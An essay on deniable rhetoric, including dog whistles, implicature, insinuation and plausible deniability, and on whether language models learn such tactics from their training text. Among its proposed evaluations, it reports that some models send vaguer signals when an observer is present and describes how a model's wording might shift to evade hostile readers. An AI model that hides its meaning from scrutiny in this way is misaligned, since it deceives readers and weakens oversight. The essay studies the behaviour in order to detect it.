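# Deniable and strategically ambiguous rhetoric in language models: whether they learn it from the communities whose text they are trained on

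## The tactics and what it would mean for a model to learn them

Deniable rhetoric conveys a point to part of an audience while leaving the speaker room to disown it later. Politicians and regulars on internet forums use it, and philosophers and linguists have studied it for decades, mostly under headings such as implicature and insinuation. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge collections of text, some of which comes from communities where people routinely talk this way. A model might pick up the habit from that text, pick up only the vocabulary, or acquire something that looks similar from a different source.

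In an invented example of this rhetoric, regulars on a town's online forum use "tourists" to mean the immigrant families who live there. A regular named Dan writes that the tourists have ruined the market square. A newcomer asks whether he means the families who run the food stalls. Dan takes it back and says he has nothing against anybody. When the newcomer presses him, he says it was a joke and people should lighten up. The next morning he uses the word again, writing, "Can't park anywhere now. Thank the tourists."

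Dan uses three tactics here. The first is a dog whistle, "tourists", which has an ordinary meaning for most hearers and a further meaning, or a further effect, for some. Philosophers disagree about how the further meaning arises. Outsiders who don't know the code see only a man complaining about holidaymakers. The second tactic is retraction and restatement, in which Dan withdraws his claim when challenged and then makes an equivalent one. The parking post shares only the coded word with the first post, so a reader who sees just one of them will miss the pattern. The third is ironic distancing, in which he calls the remark a joke so that he need not own it. These last two defences conflict, because taking a claim back concedes having made it, while calling it a joke suggests that he never really did, but in practice he needs only one of them to work at a time.

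### What a speaker says and what a speaker implicates

Most work on such talk starts from the British philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people, A and B, discussing a friend who has taken a job in a bank. A asks how the friend is getting on, and B replies that he thinks the friend is doing quite well, adding that "he likes his colleagues, and he hasn't been to prison yet." Grice used "said" in a strict sense, for what is close to the conventional meaning of the sentence. In that sense, B said that the friend has not been to prison so far. B implied something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person to give in to the temptations of the job, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice coined the term implicature for what a speaker implies in this way.

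The hearer works out the implied meaning by reasoning. Grice's cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation normally expect each other to contribute what the exchange requires. He listed four groups of maxims under this principle, which concern how much information to give, its truth and the evidence for it, its relevance, and the clarity of its expression. B's remark about prison looks irrelevant, but A has no reason to think that B has stopped cooperating, and the remark becomes relevant if B believes the friend is potentially dishonest. B knows that A can work this out, and so implicates that the friend is potentially dishonest. A hearer may grasp the implied meaning intuitively, but Grice counted it as a conversational implicature only if an argument of this kind could replace the intuition.

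To make this inference, a hearer needs the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, some background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share all of this. Dan's insiders differ from his outsiders in their background knowledge. Anyone who knows about banks and prisons can follow B, but following Dan takes time spent on the forum. Grice considered a speaker who talks obscurely in front of a child so that the other adult understands and the child does not. Dan's method has an advantage over this because "tourists" is a clear word, so an outsider has no sign that there is anything to decode.

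A speaker can cancel an implicature, which matters a great deal for deniability. B could have added, "and I don't mean he's dishonest, it's just that the police have arrested half the branch." The suggestion about the friend would disappear, and B would not have contradicted anything said earlier. The sentence about prison can be true while the suggestion of dishonesty is false, because the suggestion depends on B saying the sentence in that setting and on the assumption of cooperation. If the hearer learns something new about either, they can reach a different conclusion about what B meant.

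Context can also cancel an implicature, without any added clause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." She implicates that she is not going. She would not have done so if she had added that she might be able to leave early, or if Alan had merely asked about her plans for the day. Some suggestions are hard to cancel because they are part of a word's meaning. Someone who asserts that a man is English and therefore brave has committed to the link between the two, and cannot then deny it without seeming incoherent.

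The test has limits, and the two usual objections both apply to Dan. First, passing it does not prove that a meaning is an implicature. *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* (Walczak, 2016) points out that Grice treated it as only an indication, since speakers sometimes use words loosely and drop part of their ordinary meaning. Second, a clause that has the form of a cancellation may cancel nothing. *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test* (Blome-Tillmann, 2008) discusses an example from the philosopher Matthew Weiner, in which Sarah stands in a crowded train while Alice sprawls across two seats. Sarah says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room, then adds that she isn't saying Alice should, she is just curious. The addition makes the demand ruder. Blome-Tillmann accepts the example and adopts a weaker principle, that for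 every implicature there is some context in which the speaker could explicitly cancel it, though not necessarily the actual one. That seems right, and it means that a disclaimer is poor evidence that the implicature has been cancelled. If Dan wrote "not that I have anything against tourists", his friends would probably still understand what he had implied, just as Alice would still understand Sarah's demand.

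When the newcomer challenges Dan, his response is closer to denying than to cancelling. Witek (2024), in *Gricean insinuation and the fake one-way mirror effect*, distinguishes these two moves, which use nearly the same words. A speaker cancels to head off a misunderstanding, usually within the same utterance, but denies after somebody has objected. In Witek's example, Sally remarks that this is the third time this week she has seen John getting off the bus near Maria's place. Harry asks whether she means that the two are having an affair. Sally answers that she intended nothing of the sort and adds, "You said it, not me," trying to make Harry responsible for the thought.

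According to Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, a speaker making a full denial usually offers another meaning in place of the one withdrawn. Dan, for example, could have said that he only meant the weekend coach parties. Implicatures make such substitutes easy to find. Grice observed that there may be several ways to explain how a remark is cooperative, and that where the list of explanations is open, what the speaker implicated is to that extent indeterminate.

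Some candidates on the list are much stronger than others. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, give the example of Mary, who turns down an offer of coffee by saying that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Her reply strongly implicates that she doesn't want coffee, because it would not answer the question otherwise. It more weakly implicates that she doesn't want cola or tea, and her host has less reason to attribute that meaning to her. Witek includes piling up weak implicatures among the techniques a speaker can use to insinuate something. Theories differ on what makes a denial succeed.

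Grice explained irony along the same lines. A man says of someone who has just betrayed him, "X is a fine friend." His audience knows that he doesn't believe it, and knows that he knows they know, so they look for a related proposition he could mean and settle on the opposite. This depends on the disbelief being obvious at the time. Nothing in Dan's first post showed that he disbelieved it. Calling it a joke later, under pressure, claims the leeway people give to irony, though the post didn't meet the conditions for irony.

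### Where a model's habits could come from

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model in stages. Few developers publish the whole process, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents it for six models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

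Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The biggest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages, and four of the smaller ones trained on about 22 trillion. The model then does the same with about 1.9 trillion more carefully selected tokens, in a round the team calls mid-training. Nobody tells the model what words mean to the people who use them, but to predict the forum's posts well it has to learn that "tourists" appears there where other writers would use a different word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the general point with a model that has trained on enough nineteenth-century English romantic verse to recognise new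 poems in that style and produce more.

A source community is a group, such as Dan's forum, whose writing is part of a model's training text. The term does not imply that the model behaves like the group. A model could also learn about a group from other people's writing. For example, a newspaper article that explains the code to outsiders might teach a model what "tourists" means even if its training text included no forum posts. About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining data are machine-generated, and a model may pick up a community's phrasing indirectly from passages that software has rewritten.

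Pretraining produces a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Post-training then shapes how the model answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank competing answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. The K2 Team trained its largest model with another kind of reward, based on a verifier's score of whether the model succeeded at tasks such as searching or using tools.

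A model could also pick up a rhetorical habit in post-training, without learning it from forum text. If raters favour noncommittal answers, the model will drift towards giving them. Post-training can also bring out or suppress what the model learned in pretraining, so a habit that appears only in the finished model may still come from pretraining.

Two further sources can influence a model's output while it is in use. An operator, typically the company that runs the chatbot, can write a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's message. An instruction to sound like a blunt forum regular may be enough to produce Dan's manner. Many systems also fetch text while they answer, such as search results or recent posts, and the model continues from that text as well as from the question. Neither source alters the model itself. *Large Language Models* distinguishes instruction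 tuning, which changes the model's weights, from in-context learning, in which the model follows a pattern in the text it is given and its weights stay the same.

If a chatbot, asked about parking, writes that the tourists have taken all the spaces, the sentence alone doesn't reveal the cause. The model may have absorbed the usage from the forum in pretraining. Its raters may have liked folksy complaints, its operator may have asked for a forum regular's voice, or it may have read Dan's thread ten seconds earlier. "Tourists" may also just mean holidaymakers. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to ask again, first without the thread and then without the system prompt, and compare the base model with the finished one. Outsiders can make that comparison with K2-Horizon because its team released intermediate versions from every stage of training, though the team notes that developers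 rarely release such material. The causes can also combine, since a system prompt that asks for a forum regular's voice has little effect on a model that has never learned how one sounds.

### Four abilities

Saying that a model "has learned" deniable rhetoric could mean any of four things. It might recognise a tactic, and be able to explain whom the regulars mean by "tourists" when shown Dan's post. It might produce the tactic on request, writing a passable post in Dan's manner. It might produce it unasked, in reply to an ordinary question about parking. Or it might use the tactic strategically, being ambiguous when ambiguity is advantageous and plain otherwise.

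Grice's definition of implicature requires the speaker to have thoughts about what the hearer can work out. Whether a language model has such thoughts is a hard question, but an observer can look for all four abilities in a model's outputs without answering it.

A model may understand coded language without being able to write it convincingly, just as people can often follow a dialect they can't speak. A model that learned the code from a newspaper's explanation may know what "tourists" means and still write posts that regulars wouldn't take for genuine. It is just as possible for a model to use "tourists" in the right places, because it has learned where the word tends to occur, but fail to explain what it stands for.

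A model's success at using these tactics on request is weak evidence that it uses them unasked, because the request specifies the style, supplies an occasion and gives permission. Post-training may have made plain prose the default, so that Dan's voice appears only when a user asks for it. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world.

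Even a model that writes this way unprompted may have no strategy. It could use the coded word out of habit, at the same rate for every reader. A model that accepts a correction and repeats the error ten messages later looks much like Dan, but it may simply have lost track of the correction. Such cases lack a condition that Mazzarella quotes from the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-author, Lee: a self-interested reason to cancel the meaning with antagonistic hearers but not with cooperative ones. A single post can't show this pattern because it appears only across audiences. To find it, an evaluator would have to keep the topic fixed, vary who is reading or the consequences of an objection, and see whether the wording changes.

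## What makes an utterance deniable, and when ambiguity is strategic

Hinting is slower than saying something outright, and the hearer may miss the point, so people who hint presumably gain something by it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and his colleagues propose, in their theory of the strategic speaker, that a hint is useful when the speaker doesn't know whether the hearer will cooperate or make trouble.

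### The driver and the police officer

Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), imagine a driver stopped by a police officer for running a red light. The driver would pay a bribe to avoid the ticket, but he can't tell whether the officer is corrupt or honest. He could say nothing and take the ticket. He could offer $50 outright, but while a corrupt officer would let him go, an honest one would arrest him. Or he could wonder aloud whether they might take care of it here. A corrupt officer would understand and let him go. An honest officer would understand too, but couldn't prove in court that the remark was an offer, so he would write the ticket.

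Suppose that the fine is 100, the bribe is 50, an arrest costs the driver 1,000, and half of all officers are corrupt. Suppose also that 90% of corrupt officers accept a veiled bribe, 2% of honest officers arrest the driver for it, and all the others write the ticket. Offering a veiled bribe then costs the driver an average of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 with a corrupt officer and 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 100 = 118 with an honest one.

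| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Offers a bribe openly | 50 | 1,000 | 525 |
| Hints at a bribe | 55 | 118 | 86.5 |

Hinting is the best choice, but only by a small margin. If honest officers arrested 5% of hinting drivers instead of 2%, the average would rise to exactly 100, and hinting would be no better than saying nothing. With the reactions in the table, hinting is cheapest as long as about 0.6% to 71% of officers are honest. If fewer are honest, the driver should ask outright, and if more are, he should say nothing.

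Pinker and colleagues give a general formula for the driver's expected cost. Write *q* for the share of honest officers, *B*, *F* and *A* for the costs of the bribe, the fine and an arrest, *k* for the chance that a corrupt officer accepts, and *h* for the chance that an honest officer makes an arrest. The cost is then

*q* [*hA* + (1 − *h*)*F*] + (1 − *q*) [*kB* + (1 − *k*)*F*].

Both *h* and *k* rise as the remark becomes more direct. Directness here depends on how many readings a remark has and how many of those readings are bribe offers. A researcher can estimate it by asking people how sure they are that the speaker was offering a bribe.

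Hinting is worthwhile only because *h* and *k* rise at different rates. If both kinds of officer reacted alike, and their reactions rose linearly with directness, a hint would never be the best choice. With the invented costs, a remark that half of all officers acted on would cost 312.5, midway between the costs of silence and an open bribe. The driver would then do best to offer the bribe openly if fewer than about 5% of officers were honest, and to keep quiet otherwise.

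The two kinds of officer react differently even if they are equally sure what the driver meant. The honest one hesitates because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remark, and a failed arrest can lead to a false-arrest charge and damages against the police department. The corrupt one weighs the size of the bribe against the risk of a sting. The hinting driver therefore depends on innocent drivers making the same remark. Similarly, the word "tourists" protects Dan on the town forum only because plenty of people use it to mean holidaymakers.

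Dan doesn't risk arrest, but *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) extends the theory to situations like his by counting embarrassment and damaged relationships as penalties. Its example is a diner who wants to bribe a maître d' for a table. The diner faces no legal penalty, but the maître d' is in charge of the room and may take offence at being treated as someone for hire. Pinker and colleagues mention a restaurant critic who had to try this for a magazine. He was so anxious that he fell back on lines such as "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation." The driver faces a single officer of unknown type, whereas Dan's friends and critics all read the same post. Much the same calculation applies to Dan, with *q* as the share of hostile readers.

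### When everybody knows what the speaker meant

The theory explains why a driver would want deniability, but it doesn't explain as well how he can have any when his hint is so obvious. Lee and Pinker found that most people who read a dialogue of this kind put the chance that the driver was offering a bribe at 99%.

Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* gives an example that leaves even less doubt about what the speaker means. Lucy glares at her old rival Michael during a faculty meeting and says, "I know that nobody would ever dream of violating the confidentiality of these proceedings." She means that Michael has violated it before. Suppose that everyone in the room knows she means this, and that Lucy, if asked, would say she was making a general reminder. She still seems safer than if she had accused him by name, which needs explaining.

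Lee and Pinker argue that a hint can keep people from being certain, and can prevent mutual knowledge, the state in which I know that you know that I know, and so on. An open accusation creates that state at once. In a small room a hint doesn't help Lucy much, because everybody saw the glare and saw everybody else see it. Berstler notes that what people tacitly share in such cases is often already mutual knowledge.

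*The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability* (Peet, 2024) begins with three claims that can't all be true. The first is that a driver named Bassa makes it clear he is offering a bribe when he tells an officer that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they could settle this right now. The second is that the officer isn't in a position to hold him responsible for offering one. The third is that when it is clear that someone has done something, other people can normally hold them responsible for it. Peet resolves the conflict by distinguishing two senses of "clear". The officer can be justifiably confident that Bassa offered a bribe without knowing that he did, and holding him responsible requires knowledge.

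A person can be very confident of something without knowing it. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery should be almost certain that it will lose, but doesn't know that it will, because some ticket has to win. Peet adds a legal case in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 have paid. The chance that any given spectator gatecrashed is 99%, but most people feel that a court shouldn't convict him on that figure alone. Peet argues that a hint puts the hearer in the same position. The hearer has to guess what the speaker is taking for granted, and a careful speaker picks words that have the risky meaning on nearly every guess and a harmless meaning on a few. Some drivers are naive enough to think they can pay a fine at the roadside, and the officer can't rule out that Bassa is one of them.

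Lucy's colleagues can rule out much more. They have worked with her for years, they know about the feud, and they saw her face. If they can rule out every realistic possibility in which she was just reminding everyone of the rules, they know what she meant, and on Peet's account she has no plausible deniability. Peet accepts that a speaker can be protected even when the audience knows what she meant. An intern may know exactly what a powerful executive meant by a lewd remark and still be unable to do anything about it. Peet sets such cases aside as "implausible deniability". Lucy's case remains unexplained, since she needn't have any power over Michael.

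The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou give the denial itself a larger role. As Berstler explains their account, they first assume that you may treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. A speaker then has deniability if, once she denies having meant something, her hearer doesn't know whether she meant it. The hearer therefore can't properly accuse her, file a complaint or even privately resent her. In their final version they drop the assumption about knowledge. A speaker now has deniability if, after her denial, it would be irrational for this hearer to treat the suspected meaning as a reason for this particular action. That allows for degrees, since the same evidence might justify avoiding somebody but not reporting them.

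On this account, a denial can work without being believable. Berstler adapts a case from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in which an estate agent suggests to a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in the next town, which is historically Black. Asked whether she is saying this because they are Black, she denies that their race has anything to do with it. The couple may find her denial outrageous and still not know that it is false. Lucy is in a weaker position than the estate agent. Her colleagues expect her to deny it whether or not she meant it, so her denial gives them almost no new evidence, and they can still rationally act on what they know. Dinges and Zakkou would say that Lucy lacks deniability and has at most "untouchability", their term for the position of someone it would be unwise to challenge.

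The two accounts are similar, but they disagree about how easily a small doubt can deprive a hearer of knowledge. Dinges and Zakkou object that views like Peet's lead to scepticism about learning from what people tell us. Hearers are never quite sure what a speaker is taking for granted, and if that uncertainty is enough to deprive the officer of knowledge, it might deprive everyone else of it too. Peet thinks this conclusion can be resisted. In Peet's favour, cooperative speakers usually choose words that mean roughly the same thing on any reasonable guess about the context, while someone like Bassa deliberately chooses words whose meaning depends on which guess is right.

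Neither account does much to explain why some denials sound better than others. Mazzarella tries to explain this using relevance theory, an account of communication by the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson. In this theory, hearers assemble the context as they interpret a remark, rather than starting with a fixed one. They begin with the assumptions that come most easily to mind and add others until the remark is worth the effort. "It's a sunny day" can turn down an invitation to the cinema or express a defendant's relief at an acquittal, depending on which assumptions the hearer brings in. A speaker who denies a meaning asks the hearer to reinterpret the remark using different assumptions. Whether the denial seems plausible or barely possible depends, roughly, on how much sense the new context makes of the remark for the effort of building it.

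This explains why the estate agent's flat denial is a poor one. In another version of Camp's example, she tells a childless couple that she only meant that the area is full of families with young children, so they might find few people to socialise with. That at least gives the couple material for an alternative context. It is also easy to imagine that Lucy was giving a general reminder, because people in confidential meetings sometimes need one, but that doesn't account for the glare. Someone who reads the minutes a month later won't know about the glare and may well accept her explanation. Mazzarella's account therefore shows how Lucy could be safe from outsiders, but it doesn't explain why her colleagues would keep quiet after finding that the alternative context fits badly and rejecting it.

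Berstler answers that etiquette keeps them quiet. On her general account, a speaker has deniability when some norm forbids the audience to respond in a way the speaker wants to avoid, and speaking indirectly is a good way to get that protection. The norm may concern evidence, as it does for Dinges and Zakkou, but it doesn't have to. Under US perjury law, for example, prosecutors can charge witnesses only for falsehoods they asserted, so a witness who merely implies one can't be charged, even if the court fully understands the implication.

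Berstler calls the norm that protects Lucy two-tracking. Many groups tacitly divide their talk between an official track, where people are courteous, and an unofficial one, where they can be as nasty as they like provided they stick to hints. A further norm forbids anyone to treat an unofficial insult as something that happened officially. Michael therefore can't say, "I'm hurt that you think I'd leak," although he could have if Lucy had accused him openly. He can hint back, however. Berstler also describes open secrets, such as a family's agreement to play along when a drunken uncle explains how he lost his job. Not every rule of silence works this way. If a man hints at a complaint about his workload during a group meditation, his colleagues won't answer him, but they wouldn't have answered a direct complaint either, so he gains nothing by hinting.

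People tolerate two-tracking because it limits their quarrels. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler compares two-tracking to the Cold War, when rivals fought proxy battles partly to show each other that they wouldn't go further. Hinting at an insult also takes more skill than saying it openly, which discourages some people from trying.

Of the four accounts, Berstler's fits Lucy best, though Lucy is Berstler's own example. It fits the roadside case badly, because no etiquette stops an honest officer from arresting a stranger. She holds back because she couldn't prove the charge. Peet suspects that the dispute over whether cases like Lucy's count as deniability is only about terminology. The distinction still matters in practice, because different things would end the speaker's protection in each case. Evidence can end protection that rests on doubt. If the newcomer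 to Dan's forum collected fifty posts in which "tourists" shop, vote and send their children to the local school, the regulars could no longer plausibly claim that the word meant holidaymakers. But if the regulars had an understanding that nobody spells the word out, they would respond to the same fifty posts by saying, again, that people should lighten up.

### A test that looks at behaviour

In two experiments in *What happens in vagueness* (2025), people played an economic game in which a schemer and an accomplice could coordinate to take money from a mark. In some conditions, a cop was watching. In the first experiment, schemers were more likely to send the accomplice a vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid," when the cop was there, and the message usually recruited the accomplice. In the second, schemers wrote their own messages. These were vaguer when the cop was watching,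 and accomplices again understood them.

The second result is more informative because people who write their own messages have to think of being vague, while people who choose from a menu may pick a vague message because it looks like the clever option. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that some language models also send one another vaguer signals when an observer is present.

The same comparison can show whether a model is being strategic, as long as the friendly hearer still understands. If the accomplices had stopped joining in when the messages became vague, the schemers would have been backing off rather than being strategic.

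An evaluator could ask a model to write a post about parking for Dan's forum, saying in one version that only the regulars will read it and in another that the town's moderators will too. Neither version should mention hints or codes. The model's wording follows its audience, as the theory predicts, if it names the immigrant families for the regulars but writes "tourists" for the mixed readership, and the regulars understand both posts. If it writes "tourists" both times, that looks more like a habit. Drawing on the driver's figures, the evaluator could also make the readership gradually more hostile. A strategic speaker should go from plain speech to hints and eventually to silence. A model that keeps hinting however bad the odds become is probably not responding to them.

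However, vaguer wording in front of critics can have an innocent cause, such as politeness. Lee and Pinker tested whether hinting is just an extreme form of politeness. In their study, 114 people read four stories in which a speaker wanted to seduce a date, bribe an officer, threaten a student or get help at work with a statistical analysis. They then judged how likely the speaker was to use each of five wordings, from blunt to very indirect. For the request at work, the stories varied the other person's rank, how well the two knew each other, and whether the job would take a few minutes or more than three hours. The awkwardness of the request affected how politely people expected the speaker to ask, but it didn't make them expect hints. They expected hints when the speaker couldn't tell how the other person would take the proposal. An evaluator should therefore score politeness and vagueness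 separately. A model that adds "I may be wrong, but" when the moderators arrive has become more polite, but its claim may be as plain as before.

People also use vague language because it leaves room to adjust. In *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, participants chose between specific and vague joint plans, and they tended to pick the vague plan when a specific one risked committing them to a bad arrangement. For example, "Let's share the load" is a poor plan for cleaning an ordinary house but a sensible one if the house has twelve bedrooms. A model writing for a larger and more mixed readership might be vaguer for that reason alone. To control for this, an experiment can add harmless strangers to the readership in one condition and an equal number of hostile strangers in another. Only a difference between those two conditions points to deniability. Even then, some of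 the difference could come from an effort to please everybody, since vagueness can also widen a speaker's appeal. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) cites experiments on political messages that found this effect, with more than 22,000 people in 14 European countries.

A test of single messages will also miss speakers who decide afterwards what they meant. *Manipulative underspecification* (2025) uses the term "pied piping" for leaving several readings open, waiting for the audience's reaction, and then committing to whichever reading suits. This lets the speaker either own the claim or disown it. The opening message might be identical for every audience, so an evaluator would have to send an approving reply in one version of the conversation and a hostile reply in another, then compare the model's later accounts of what it said.

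### Whether a model can have a strategy

Someone could accept all these results and still object to the word "strategic". The driver hints because he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. A language model, on this view, has no desires, no fines to avoid and no reputation to protect. It produces likely continuations of text, some of which happen to be vague. If it has no intentions, it can't intend to be ambiguous, so it is wrong to call its output a strategy.

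The test works whether or not models have intentions, because it uses only what they write. *What happens in vagueness* compared messages sent with the cop present to messages sent without, which didn't require knowing what the schemers were thinking. The theory draws on biology as well as psychology. Lee and Pinker treat signalling as the result of an evolutionary arms race between signallers and sceptical receivers, drawing on Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who described animal signals as attempts to manipulate the receiver. Selection can fit a signal to its audience without any animal planning it.

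Training could have a similar effect on a model. Raters' preferences could teach it to hint at groups it would otherwise name, perhaps especially in contexts like those the raters saw. The model might also have learned from ordinary text that people write more guardedly when their manager is copied in. Either process could make its wording vary with the audience, whether or not it has anything that should be called an intention.

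An evaluator who calls a model's ambiguity "strategic" in this sense can predict what it will do the next time a hostile reader appears, which is enough for most practical purposes. The label doesn't show that the model is lying or that anyone should blame it. Deniability still raises the question of intention, because Peet, Dinges and Zakkou are all concerned with whether a hearer can know what the speaker meant. If a model never means anything, then "I didn't mean that" is true whenever the model writes it, even about the most obvious hint.

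### Who can disown what a model writes

Suppose a candidate for the town council asks a chatbot for a leaflet about parking and prints the result with "Thank the tourists" at the bottom. The regulars from Dan's forum are delighted, and a local reporter starts asking questions.

Deniability benefits the model least, because it has no council seat to lose. Etiquette probably doesn't protect it either. The norms Berstler describes exist to keep the peace between people who have to go on dealing with each other, and few users would feel rude repeatedly asking a chatbot to clarify "tourists".

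The candidate gains much more. She can say that the chatbot chose the word and that she had never heard of its other meaning. This is a good excuse by Peet's standard, because many people who use chatbots have never visited the forum, and the reporter can't easily rule out that she is one of them. It also fits Mazzarella's account, since the reporter can make sense of the leaflet with only one ordinary assumption, that people print what chatbots give them without reading it closely. The developer can say, probably truthfully, that nobody at the company knew about the code and that nobody could have read the trillions of tokens the model trained on. The chatbot's operator can blame the developer. The reporter may end up sure that the leaflet carries the second meaning but unable to hold any particular person responsible for it.

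These excuses are easier to check than the driver's, though, because a request to a chatbot often leaves a written record, and his thoughts at the roadside left none. If the log shows that the candidate asked for a phrase "our people will understand", she can't credibly claim ignorance. An operator's system prompt or a developer's instructions to its raters could undermine their excuses in the same way. How much deniability each of them has depends largely on who can obtain those records. The candidate also can't plead ignorance again if she reprints the leaflet after the reporter has explained the word to her.

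## Insinuation, vague wording and true but misleading statements

Suppose a customer in the market square asks Dan about the noodle stall. He wants her to think its kitchen is dirty, but he doesn't want anyone to quote him saying so. He tells her, "I've never been ill after eating at the other stalls."

This is an insinuation, which Camp describes in *Just saying, just kidding* as saying something harmless in order to communicate something riskier that stays unstated. If the cook complains, Dan can say that he was only reporting on the other stalls. In one of Camp's examples, taken from a 1926 newspaper report, a gang of Detroit bank robbers picked up a cashier in the street and asked him whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to break up his nice little family.

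Anyone who denies a hint needs a harmless explanation ready. Dan could say that he has never eaten at the noodle stall and is sticking to what he knows. Philosophers disagree about how far such an explanation protects him. Elizabeth Fricker holds that hearers can hold a speaker to what she states but never to what she insinuates, because she can always lie about her private intentions. Camp replies that some remarks have only one reasonable reading. If Dan had told the customer to enjoy her noodles and keep the hospital's number handy, people could hold him to the warning without knowing his private thoughts. *Insinuation is committing* (2022) describes a related dispute over whether insinuators commit themselves to the hidden message. The older view is that they don't, because they can deny it. Camp and the linguist Bruce Fraser say they do, because they intend the hearer to recognise it.

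Speakers can sometimes deny what they meant even when they state something outright. In an example from *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability*, friends are working out how many cars they need for a trip to a theme park. One of them, who hates fun, tells the others that Matt has three kids. Matt has five, so there isn't enough room. When the others complain, the speaker can say that he meant at least three.

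Monaco, in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, agrees with Camp that the hearer is meant to recognise what the speaker is doing. A diner who tells a waiter that he is very hungry, and that people surely don't tip well here, is offering a bribe that works only if the waiter recognises it. But Monaco thinks Camp and Pinker go too far in assuming that an insinuator also intends to deny the insinuation if the hearer turns out to be hostile. Someone can deliberately say something deniable without planning to deny it, as Dan might if he were quite willing to repeat his opinion of the kitchen to the cook's face.

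### Politeness, honest hedging, paltering and weasel words

Much indirect speech is merely polite. A guest who asks, "Can you reach the salt?" is making a request, and the phrase is so familiar that, as Monaco points out, she couldn't deny it. Other polite hints are deniable, and Camp counts some of them as insinuations, such as a tactful hint about a partner's housework. Dan's remark, "You might like the stall next door better," is a borderline case. If he just finds the noodles bland and wants to spare the cook's feelings, he is being polite and would probably admit it if asked. But if he wants the customer to suspect the kitchen, he is hinting at something he may later want to deny.

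An honest hedge matches the speaker's evidence. If Dan half remembers a notice in the window, he can fairly say "There may have been a hygiene problem there last year." If he remembers nothing, the same sentence is a smear. The customer can't tell from the sentence whether he has any evidence, but she can ask him why he thinks so. An honest hedger can usually answer, and becomes more definite as he learns more.

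Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Dan could say, "The health inspectors have been there twice this month," and leave out that they visit every stall twice a month. This is also an insinuation if he wants the customer to notice that he is warning her, but it is only paltering if he wants her to take the visits as plain news and draw the false conclusion herself. An insinuation can suggest something true, since the kitchen may really be dirty, whereas paltering always aims at a false impression.

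Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a claim anyone could check. In "Some people say the kitchen isn't clean," the accusation is explicit, but the customer doesn't know whom to ask about it. If Dan's tone makes clear that he is one of those people, the sentence is also an insinuation.

### How far people hold speakers to a hint

In 2017 James Comey, the former director of the FBI, testified to a Senate committee that President Trump had said to him about Michael Flynn, "I hope you can let this go." Senator James Risch pointed out that the wording wasn't an order. Comey agreed but said he had taken it as a direction. Camp uses the exchange to show how far a speaker's defenders can exploit the gap between words and meaning.

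Experiments on ordinary readers have had mixed results. In *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) asked people to imagine supervising a design team whose projector has disappeared just before a presentation. One colleague, Adam, says that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Another, Joe, says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. Both turn out to be wrong, because somebody had misplaced the projector. Participants then decided which colleague should get a demeaning project and which to ask for advice about a kindergarten.

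Across four stories of this kind, 30 of 41 readers (73%) preferred to trust the colleague who had only implied the false message. In a repeat of the experiment, 35 of 50 (70%) did. Readers showed no significant preference about whom to punish in either experiment. They trusted speakers who took a claim for granted no more than speakers who stated it outright. For example, "It was Louis who removed the projector" takes for granted that someone removed the projector.

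These figures include only readers who agreed that the hinting colleague had meant the false message. In the two comparisons that involved a hint, 130 of 210 readers said that he hadn't meant it or that they didn't know. Joe's kind of hint was evidently easy to interpret in other ways.

Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, found that hinting protects a speaker much less when the hint is a promise. In one of their stories, Thomas invites James to a lunch where everybody brings food to share. James answers, "Sure, I'll be there!" and arrives with no food. Readers were about as likely to say that he owed an apology, and about as unwilling to rely on him in future, as when he had said outright that he would bring some. They were only slightly more likely to say he had broken a promise when the promise was explicit. Whether Thomas was counting on the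 food made a large difference. When Thomas had made clear that there would be enough for everyone, readers largely forgave James for breaking even an explicit promise.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mazzarella and colleagues made readers choose between two people who had both been wrong about a fact, so a slight preference was enough to produce a majority. Bonalumi and colleagues had each reader rate one person who had let somebody down. James's reply also has hardly any reasonable reading on which he wasn't agreeing to bring food, and Camp would expect a hint that clear not to protect him. Deliberate deception may weaken the protection further. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, by Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, presents experimental evidence against the view, widely accepted among philosophers, that deceiving someone by implicature isn't lying.

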